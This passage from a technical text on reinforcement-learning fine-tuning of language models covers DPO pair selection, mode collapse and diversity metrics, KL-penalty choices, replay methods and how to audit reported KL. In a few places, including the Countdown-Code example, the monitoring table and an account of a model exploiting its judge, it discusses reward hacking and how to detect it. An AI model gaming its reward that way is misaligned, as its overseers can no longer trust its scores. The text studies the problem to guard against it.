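Demonstrations can also rule out correct responses that people don't write. If a feature never appears in the human data, the ideal discriminator gives it a D of zero, and a correct response with that feature scores no higher than a wrong one. This would happen to a rewrite that improves a badly designed program. Choosing features that ignore harmless differences reduces the problem. The policy may also copy faults in the demonstrations. Perfect matching in Countdown-Code would have preserved some hacking, and VARL's 1% rate came from a discriminator that was still adapting, so that rate isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

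### Chosen and rejected responses

DPO uses two reference outputs for each prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Its loss follows from the KL-penalised target. Solving p = ρ · exp(r/β)/Z for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ p(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β · log Z.

DPO puts the policy in place of p and inserts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

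−log σ( β · log [ π(y⁺|x)/ρ(y⁺|x) ] − β · log [ π(y⁻|x)/ρ(y⁻|x) ] ).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and that of the rejected response by 12. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, although the chosen response is only 14% as probable as before. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which don't enter the loss. A good answer that shares features with the rejected response can also become less likely.

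### Which response to reject

A common recipe samples several responses from the model, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that its results stop improving, and often get worse, as the number of samples grows from 5 to 200. To find out why, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the sigmoid) of each prompt's scores. They took the responses scoring nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

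Training usually worked best when the chosen response scored near μ + 2σ and the rejected one near μ − 2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, about three percentage points more than when it was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When the rejected response was at μ + σ instead, the win rate fell to 34.6% because the two responses were too similar in quality. Pairing the extremes produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy can learn to avoid it without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

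Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response, but the worst of only five as the rejected one. With this rule, results generally improved as the number of samples grew. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed scores it lies on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. So the rejected response's exact position may matter less than avoiding both extreme failures and responses that score almost as well as the chosen one.

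The rejected response can come from a model other than the one being trained. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on a stronger model's answers and then applied DPO. The chosen responses were correct answers from the stronger model, and the rejected ones were wrong answers. On programming problems, wrong answers from smaller, untrained models worked better than the trained model's own mistakes in all 18 combinations they tried. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its original version's mistakes with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%. The smaller models also used 0.9% to 50% as much computation to generate the responses.

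Cai and colleagues attribute part of the gain to how likely the rejected responses are under DPO's reference model. A strong model's wrong answers often share most of their content with a correct one. For example, if a task requires max(xs), the largest number in a list, then max(0, max(xs)) is wrong only when every number is negative. Penalising it also penalises much of the correct solution, while min(xs) gives a clearer contrast. Cai and colleagues tested this by sampling eight wrong answers per problem from one model and selecting for either low or high likelihood, with length and the share of passed tests kept nearly equal. Selecting for low likelihood gave better results with every source, by up to 1.3 percentage points.

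Low likelihood alone doesn't make a rejected response useful, however. Using meaningless text as the rejected response generally helped little more than further training on the chosen responses alone. Wrong programs written for other problems helped more, even with their tokens shuffled, so part of the benefit comes from contrast with the general features of code. Together with Xiao and colleagues' results, this favours rejected responses that attempt the right kind of task and fail clearly. But Xiao and colleagues drew both responses from the model being trained and ranked them by a learned reward, while Cai and colleagues used a stronger model's answers and a programmatic check. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which safety training on pairs from several models taught superficial shortcuts, a risk when the two responses differ in style as well as quality.

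Comparing two complete attempts at a task with many steps doesn't show which step went wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a method that compares single actions instead, for agents that use web pages. A checker passes or fails each action, and the training code finds two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions. The chosen response is the action that passed, such as setting a ticket's priority to "High", and the rejected response is the one that failed, such as setting it to "Low". This way, training doesn't penalise the correct steps that came before the mistake.

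## Effects on the diversity of outputs

A policy can answer nearly every prompt correctly and still give the same answer each time. This narrowing onto a few kinds of good response is called *mode collapse*. It matters to users who want alternatives and to teams that sample many responses and keep the best. It also affects training, because a policy learns only from responses it samples or the team has stored.

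### Measuring diversity

Entropy is the easiest measure of diversity to log, but it also includes variation in wording and among wrong answers. A model that phrases one proof in many ways can have higher entropy than a model that alternates between two proofs in fixed wording. Measures based on distinct word sequences have the same weakness.

For tasks with a checker, researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If c of n responses to a prompt are correct, the standard estimate is

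pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaged over prompts, pass@k can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves half the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Its accuracy is 27.5% and its pass@64 is 98%. If training makes the easier prompts certain and the harder ones impossible, accuracy rises to 50%, but pass@64 falls to 50%.

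However, a policy that always repeats one correct answer has a perfect pass@k. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

Counting distinct solutions requires a rule for when two solutions differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench, whose checkers report both whether a response is correct and which type of solution it uses. Let P be the chance that a response is correct, and q the share of correct responses that use a given type. The expected number of distinct correct types in k samples is

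distinct@k = Σ [ 1 − (1 − P·q)^k ], summed over types.

This also rises with accuracy, so the researchers propose pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct responses are of different types:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q².

Two invented policies show why the choice matters.

| | Varied but weak | Accurate but narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct response | 10% | 90% |
| Split of correct responses | 25% on each of four types | 95% and 5% on two types |
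| pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.095 |

Only PCMD identifies the second policy as the less diverse one. But PCMD is undefined on prompts where a policy almost never succeeds, and it doesn't show whether the alternatives are useful.

### Early findings and where they stand

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's responses to a given prompt less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Trained models were more accurate on single attempts, but their base models overtook them when both could make many attempts. The researchers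 concluded that training mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

Later work has reproduced this crossover, but not everywhere. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. After training with GRPO, the model did much better on single attempts, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. By contrast, when Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics without a KL penalty, pass@16 rose for every model on all six benchmarks. The base models might still overtake the trained ones at a larger k, although a solution that appears once in 256 attempts is far less useful than one that appears in half of them.

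The evidence that models lose variety among correct answers is more consistent. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three algorithms, and PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On one programming task, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22.

Answers from leading models also vary very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 responses were correct, but the eight responses to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Even 512 responses missed many known solutions. The test doesn't show how much of this lack of variety comes from reinforcement learning, because it didn't compare the model with an earlier checkpoint. Combining responses from two models found more solutions than either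 model alone. Raising the sampling temperature also helped, but sometimes reduced accuracy.

### What the target distribution does with rare answers

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show why the optimum itself often lacks diversity.

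If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 10⁴³. A learned reward model can easily give two equally good essays scores that differ by 0.1, and the optimal policy at β = 0.001 would then practically never produce the lower-scoring one.

If two correct answers receive equal rewards and one is a thousand times rarer than the other under the reference model, it remains a thousand times rarer after fine-tuning, whatever the value of β.

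A rare answer with a higher reward overtakes a common one when β falls below

(r₂ − r₁) / ( log ρ₁ − log ρ₂ ),

where response 2 is the rare one. In the four-response example, D has a reward of 2 and a reference probability of 0.05, while B has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.30, so D overtakes B below β = 0.56. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small problem with two high-reward regions. It predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

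This theory doesn't fully explain why diversity falls when every correct answer earns the same reward. In that case, the optimum keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions, so PCMD on each prompt stays exactly where it was. The pass rate p on each prompt rises to

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / ( p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p ).

With pass/fail rewards and a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.25, the optimal policy raises a pass rate of 1% to 36%. The pass rate doesn't fall on any prompt, so pass@k can't fall either. If a model trained with pass/fail rewards has lost solutions that its reference model could find, then training either didn't reach this optimum or used an objective without a KL penalty.

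*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the weak sense that every response keeps a probability above zero. A response that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another meets this condition but would never be seen in practice.

### A reward bonus for rare good answers

The ratio formula also shows how to make two good answers equally likely. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, the target distribution gives C a probability of 0.729 and D 0.243, because C is three times as likely as D under the reference model. Adding β · ln 3 ≈ 0.27 to D's reward cancels this advantage and gives both a probability of 0.49.

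GX-Chen and colleagues apply this idea in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The team sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch, the code takes the good response z that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor, and changes the reward of every good response y to

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · ( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) ).

Other responses keep their original rewards. Subtracting the usual penalty, β · log(π/ρ), from the new reward gives

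r(z) + β · log ρ(z) − β · log π(y).

The reference probability of y cancels, so the objective now favours spreading probability evenly over good responses. The penalty is unchanged for poor responses.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and also learned the required format.

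They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer chat prompts, using a learned reward model. They used a second reward model and a count of distinct kinds of answer as separate checks. RLOO, another baseline, compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group.

| | Training reward | Second model's reward | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
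| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows much sign of greater variety. Diversity measured with text embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, was lower after training than before for all four methods. In a third test, on designing drug-like molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with similar structural variety.

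With long texts, MARA risks favouring solutions that can be worded in many ways, because it equalises the probabilities of individual responses and each wording counts as a separate response. It also rewards responses for being unlikely under the reference model, even awkward ones, as long as they pass the threshold. If a correct solution has a log-probability 200 nats below the anchor's, its bonus is 0.2 at β = 0.001 but 10 at β = 0.05, far more than the usual reward for being correct.

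### Why training loses more variety than the target

With pass/fail rewards, chance alone can start a collapse in diversity. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, including two equally likely types of correct answer. With unlimited samples per update, the two types would stay equally likely. With 8, 16 or 32 samples, one type gradually became more likely than the other, generally faster with fewer samples. A type that happens to appear more often gets more reinforcement, so it is more likely to appear in the next batch.

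The researchers then ran 900 simulations with β at 0.01 or 0.05, some of them with types of unequal size. In 92.4% of the runs, one type became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group would contain fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of these types recovered within the next 200 updates. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. At β = 0.01, it subtracts only 0.007 from the reward for a type that has doubled in probability, while a correct response receives a reward of 1. Once a type stops appearing in the samples, the policy gets no direct signal to bring it back.

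*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes don't receive more total reinforcement just because they appear more often. Outcomes then end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. In the four-response example, C and D would each get a probability of 0.4, but B, whose reward is half as large, would still get 0.2. Applying the method to text would require estimating the probability of an outcome, such as a final answer, that many different responses can reach.

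Even with unlimited samples, a small β can favour a narrow policy when the network can't represent the target exactly. In a toy example from Dymetman, three of five possible answers are correct, and the base model is right half the time. The table compares two of the candidate policies.

| | Balanced | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 93% | 98% |
| Split among the three correct answers | 20 : 44 : 36 | 5 : 5 : 90 |
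| PCMD | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| KL from the base model (nats) | 0.44 | 1.22 |

The concentrated policy earns 0.05 more reward than the balanced policy, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.78 nats higher. It therefore has the better penalised score whenever β, the weight on the KL penalty, is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. However, the balanced policy is much closer to the ideal of always being correct while keeping the original proportions.

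Dymetman suggests choosing a desired pass rate μ instead of choosing β directly. Rearranging the earlier formula for p′ gives

1/β = ln[ μ/(1 − μ) ] − ln[ p/(1 − p) ].

In theory, a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.23 is small enough to raise a pass rate from 20% to 95%. By this calculation, values like 0.001 add pressure towards concentration well beyond the point where the target policy is almost always correct. Actual training may still need a smaller β than the formula suggests, because the penalty also applies to accidental divergence from the reference model caused by the network's updates.

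### Forward or reverse KL

Textbooks describe forward KL as "mass-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking". These terms come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. For example, if we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while forward KL spreads it across both. A model that is flexible enough could match the whole distribution in either case.

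Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty involves two choices of KL direction, one for the penalty and one for fitting the policy to the resulting target. With the standard penalty, both are reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target but doesn't turn training into a forward-KL fit to a fixed target. For single-token responses, using k3 in the loss produces the same new target. This target also keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so C remains three times as likely as D.

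Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, nevertheless found a practical advantage for forward KL. They used the Bird dataset to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on Bird, on a second set of queries called Spider, and on mathematics, which the training didn't cover. The mathematics column averages pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64 results from six benchmarks.

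| | Bird, single answer (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) | Mathematics, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on Bird. Forward KL did better on the other tests, so its main benefit in this experiment was preventing forgetting.

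The method changes which prompts get a KL term as well as the term's direction. Before training, the base model answers each prompt eight times. Prompts that it solves at least six times get only the forward-KL term, computed on stored correct answers, while the rest get the reward with no penalty. Because the stored answers are fixed, minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on them. The benefit could therefore come from rehearsing old answers, from removing the penalty on hard prompts, or from both.

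A related version used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both models with their average. When the researchers applied it to every prompt and kept all prompts in reward training, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the base model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Li, Galhotra and Cardie later tested the prompt-splitting method on mathematics with Qwen2.5-0.5B and found no benefit, with an average pass@8 of 45.1% compared with 45.4% for GRPO.

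Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with their method, which penalizes each token for later divergence. With the k3 estimator, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500. Forward KL did better only on the 2025 AIME. They suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. This result comes from a single small model, but it is a reason not to treat high entropy as evidence of broad problem-solving ability.

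Many of these claims are compatible. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the exact optimum, and Dymetman describes what can happen when a network can't reach it. Neither rules out the result of Li, Zhou and colleagues, whose method preserves answers by training on them directly.

The evidence conflicts on whether a reverse-KL penalty reduces diversity. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that it actively narrows the policy. Their mathematics results fit this claim, but on Bird the penalty raised pass@16 by four percentage points over GRPO without one. Kruszewski and colleagues also found that a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 improved single-attempt accuracy on Lean proofs while largely preserving the base model's coverage. The penalty can therefore protect diversity on the training task, but it may not do so on other tasks.

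The results on mathematics also differ on which direction of KL gives the better pass@k. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got an average of 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL, whereas Yao and colleagues got the better result with reverse KL. The studies used different models, applied the penalty to different prompts and computed forward KL from different samples, so neither establishes a general rule.

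### Replaying verified solutions

A training run can also preserve variety by storing solutions and training on them again. The method of d'Aliberti and colleagues keeps one example of each type of correct solution found for a prompt, up to 16 types. It regularly trains the model on all the stored examples for a prompt, giving each the same weight regardless of how often that type was found.

In October 2026, the researchers published a comparison of this method with a KL penalty measured from the initial model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using Dr. GRPO with either replay or a KL penalty, testing six values of the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.3. The next table shows two tasks at β = 0.3. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients that meet nutritional targets, and each valid set of ingredients counts as a separate type of solution. In MathIR, it chooses a sequence of algebraic steps,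 and each different route to the answer counts as a separate type.

| Task and method | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The KL penalty did better than replay on both measures in PantryPlan, where the initial model's PCMD was already 0.91. Staying close to this model preserved a wide range of valid answers. In MathIR, the penalty kept slightly more variety among correct answers, but the policy rarely produced a correct answer. Replay had the better balance of accuracy and diversity there and in graph colouring.

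The formula for the penalised optimum helps explain why the quality of the reference model matters. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 28. If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, the pass rate can rise to 88%. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the pass rate can rise only to 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 0.20. A strong penalty therefore preserves diversity well when the reference model already produces varied correct answers fairly often, but when correct answers are very rare, it mostly keeps the model producing wrong ones.

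Replay has a different limit, since it can preserve only solutions the policy has found. But once the policy has succeeded, it can keep learning from that success even if no new sample succeeds. This helps with accuracy as well as variety. In the programming task, only 1.5% of the groups sampled during ordinary Dr. GRPO training contained both right and wrong answers, so the other 98.5% gave no reward signal.

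On average over all five tasks, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's pass@8 by 0.34 and its PCMD by 0.29. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gains were 0.28 and 0.13. Weighting the replayed solutions equally, rather than by how often the policy found them, added about 0.32 solution types per prompt in eight samples, with no clear change in pass@8.

Most of these tasks are synthetic and have short answers that a program can sort into types. On programming problems written by people, replay raised the share of correct responses during training by only 1.4 percentage points. Replay also requires an additional training update on the stored examples, and the team has to decide which differences between solutions matter.

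Li, Galhotra and Cardie use replay to protect solutions the base model could already produce. Before training, they sample 128 responses per prompt and store a varied selection of the correct ones, using text embeddings to measure variety. Their code trains on a stored response only if it has become less likely than under the base model, and concentrates on the tokens whose probability has fallen most. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 44.2% for the base model. Single-answer accuracy was almost the same as with GRPO.

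### Training towards the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues use samples from the current policy to train it directly towards the filtered model, which is the reference model with its incorrect responses removed. They call this distributional matching because they first choose the target distribution and then the divergence used to approach it.

Ordinary reverse KL doesn't work when the target is the filtered model, which gives wrong answers zero probability. A language model always gives them some probability, so the reverse KL from the policy to the filtered model is infinite. The forward KL from the filtered model to the policy remains finite. The method uses a family of divergences with a setting α, where 0 gives forward KL and values close to 1 behave like ordinary reinforcement learning.

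The training code compares each correct response's probability under the filtered model, p*, with its probability under the policy. Apart from a constant and an upper limit that prevents unstable updates, the response's credit is

( p*(y) / π(y) )^(1 − α).

Wrong answers get zero credit. In the four-response example, the filtered model gives C and D probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the policy has drifted to 0.95 and 0.04. Their credits would then be:

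| α | Credit for C | Credit for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.50 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A low α gives much more credit to correct answers that the policy rarely produces. When α is near 1, every correct answer gets almost the same credit, so nothing corrects the policy's drift. Calculating p* requires the base model's pass rate on each prompt, which the code estimates from the training samples.

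The experiments used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 Lean problems for training and 200 for testing. At α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of the methods compared and clearly beat the base model on single attempts. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually kept more coverage. Using a wider range of earlier theorems and proof commands in proofs was associated with higher pass@256 but lower pass@1, so no setting was best for both.

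Changes on individual problems followed the same pattern. GRPO and the α = 0.999 version made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but some that the base model could solve became unsolvable within the same number of attempts. With α = 0.25, or with GRPO and a strong KL penalty, fewer problems became easy, but only three became unsolvable.

Matching the filtered model preserves the base model's proportions among correct answers, rather than making rare correct answers as common as frequent ones, which is MARA's aim. It suits cases where the base model's preferences among correct answers are worth keeping and it is practical to sample many attempts per problem. The evidence so far comes from one model and one kind of task. Training was unstable at low values of α without the upper limit on credit.

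## Checking how far a trained model has moved

A team may report a single KL figure for a finished run, such as 0.005, without explaining how they computed it. That figure can describe a slight change or a very large one, depending on the unit, the prompts, the reference model and the estimator. Anyone who has the weights of both the trained model and the reference model can measure the divergence again.

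### Reading a reported KL

Many training logs give the KL per token, while the target distribution and the best-of-n bound concern whole responses. The conversion is

KL per response = KL per token × average number of tokens per response.

At a KL divergence of 0.005 nats per token, a policy that writes 2,000 tokens per response is 10 nats from its reference model. By the usual bound, picking the best of about 60,000 responses would move the output distribution equally far. For 100-token responses, the same per-token rate gives 0.5 nats, which is between best-of-3 and best-of-4. A policy at 10 nats can still be much worse than best-of-60,000 sampling at the same distance, because much of its movement may not increase the reward.

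Multiplying the per-token figure by the average response length gives the correct per-response figure only if the per-token average pools all the tokens in the batch. Some code averages within each response first and then across responses. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 10,000, and each has a total log-ratio of 10 nats. Pooling gives 20/10,100, or about 0.002 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 5,050 gives the correct 10 nats. Averaging the two per-token rates, 0.1 and 0.001, gives 0.0505, which converts to 255 nats.

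For agents that use tools, the token count used to calculate KL per token should include only tokens that the model wrote. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a search agent, released in December 2026, that trained with up to 150 tool calls in a context of 128,000 tokens. Search results can fill much of such a context, and counting them would make the KL per token look too small.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the unit. An average of 10 nats could mean 10 nats on every prompt, or 1 nat on 90% of prompts and 91 nats on the rest. Training logs normally cover only training prompts. If the code discards groups in which every response earns the same reward, the logged average may exclude those groups too.

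If the reference model was reset during the run, the logged KL leaves out any movement before the last reset. Some logs record only the divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, which can stay small even when the model has moved far from its starting point.

The average of k1 is the safest estimator for a final report because it is unbiased and doesn't produce the huge values that k3 can. Its noise is manageable. When the differences per token are small and roughly independent, the variance of a response's total log-ratio is about twice the KL. At 10 nats, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and 100 responses give a standard error of about 0.45. The real error is usually larger because responses vary in length and difficulty. The samples must come from the policy at temperature 1, with no truncation of unlikely tokens. Many benchmarks use a lower temperature, and averaging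 log-ratios over those samples doesn't estimate the policy's KL.

### Why totals mean less for long reasoning

Responses during reinforcement learning of the *Olmo 3* reasoning models averaged 14,628 tokens. At 0.005 nats per token, the total KL divergence would be 73 nats, and best-of-n sampling would need about 10³² samples to match it.

Most of a total that large may concern wording. Suppose a reference model solves 20% of problems and training raises this to 90%. The smallest divergence that achieves the change is

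0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15 nats.

If the measured total is 73 nats, the other 72 come from changes that this improvement didn't strictly require, such as a different order of steps, more checking or new stock phrases. Some of these changes may have helped the network find the correct answers and others may be accidental, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

If a policy's responses double in length while the KL per token stays the same, the KL per response also doubles. An average per token does not show where the change occurred, since ten tokens with log-ratios of 5 nats each add as much to the total as 10,000 tokens with log-ratios of 0.005 nats each. A useful report therefore gives KL per token, KL per response and average length, and lists some of the tokens with the largest log-ratios.

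### What to record during training

KL measures how far the model has moved, but not whether it has improved. The log should also contain the proxy reward, a held-out judge's score, entropy, response length and sample responses for people to read. A held-out judge is a scorer never used in training, preferably a different kind of model with different instructions. It should score the same set of prompts each time, so that any change in its average score comes from the policy.

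| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises, held-out judge's score falls | Reward hacking | Responses on which the two scores differ most |
| Entropy drops early, then reward stalls | The policy has settled on a few approaches | pass@k against the starting model |
| Reward and length rise together | Useful reasoning, or a scorer that favours length | Scores of responses with similar lengths |
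| KL rises, both scores stay flat | Accidental drift | The penalty's gradient and the learning rate |
| KL and gradient size jump together | A newly found exploit, or an unstable update | Samples from before and after the jump |
| KL and reward both stay flat | A penalty that is too strong, or too few prompts with mixed results | A short run with lower β; the share of mixed groups |
| Training reward rises, scores on other tasks fall | Specialisation or forgetting | A wider mix of training prompts |

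Logging gradient size adds almost no overhead. In a run with a language-model judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow when the model began to exploit the judge and the model's true accuracy collapsed. Gradients also grow for harmless reasons, so a jump justifies reading samples but doesn't prove hacking.

Proxy reward alone is a poor way to compare runs. The *Olmo 3* team trained some models on a single kind of prompt and others on a mixture. The single-domain runs reached higher training rewards in their own domains, but the mixed run did as well or better on the benchmarks. In one case, training only on requests with checkable constraints raised the score on IFEval, which tests such requests, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, which measures general chat quality. The mixed run kept both scores high, which the team attributes to the judge's reward for chat responses.

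Entropy also needs a second measurement, pass@k, because an early fall in entropy is worrying mainly when pass@k falls with it. *Olmo 3* compared two starting points for reinforcement learning, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after an additional round of DPO. The DPO model had lower entropy but higher pass@k on AIME problems for every k up to 32. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it averaged 74.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 71.9 for the model that started from supervised fine-tuning alone.

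People who read a model's responses can find problems that scores miss. When the *Olmo 3* team varied the maximum response length for its chat models, benchmark scores barely changed, but staff who tried them noticed undesirable behaviour at two of the settings. If a fault appears in 5% of responses, reading 60 random ones gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It also helps to read the highest-scoring responses, where exploits of the proxy reward are most likely to appear.

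### What small and large divergences leave open

A policy can have a low KL and still have serious faults. In the earlier Countdown-Code example, the policy that always hacks could be only 4.6 nats from its reference model, or 0.0023 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. Faults on rare prompts are even easier to miss. If the policy behaves completely differently on one prompt in 1,000, with a KL of 100 nats on that prompt, the average rises by only 0.1 nats. A low KL also means that the policy has kept most of the reference model's faults.

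A high KL can be harmless. If a policy opens every answer with a phrase that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million probability, its KL from the reference is at least 13.8 nats, even if the rest of each answer is unchanged. Learning to reason at length or fixing a reference model that rarely gives good answers can require much larger changes.

KL is therefore most useful for deciding where to look. An auditor can sort responses by log-ratio and read the extreme ones, compare the average across types of prompt, and check whether later checkpoints improve as they move further from the reference model.

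### KL as a predictor of lost abilities

Testing for forgetting is difficult because a language model has too many abilities to list. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that the divergence on the new task alone can predict how much ability the model loses on other tasks.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. GRPO used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, each model was tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, the paper compares the best trade-offs each method reached across dozens of trained models. With GRPO, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly constant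 as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more on the old ones, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

To find what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on forward KL, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. Reverse KL explained 93%, changes in the network's weights 34% to 58%, and changes in its internal activations 52% to 55%. For the language models, forward KL explained less of the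 variation, at 71%.

Two further tests support a causal reading. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, they tried reinforcement learning that trains only on correct answers sampled from the current policy. This caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that also trained against wrong answers caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. So the benefit seems to come from sampling the current policy. Each update reweights responses that the model already produces, which favours nearby solutions.

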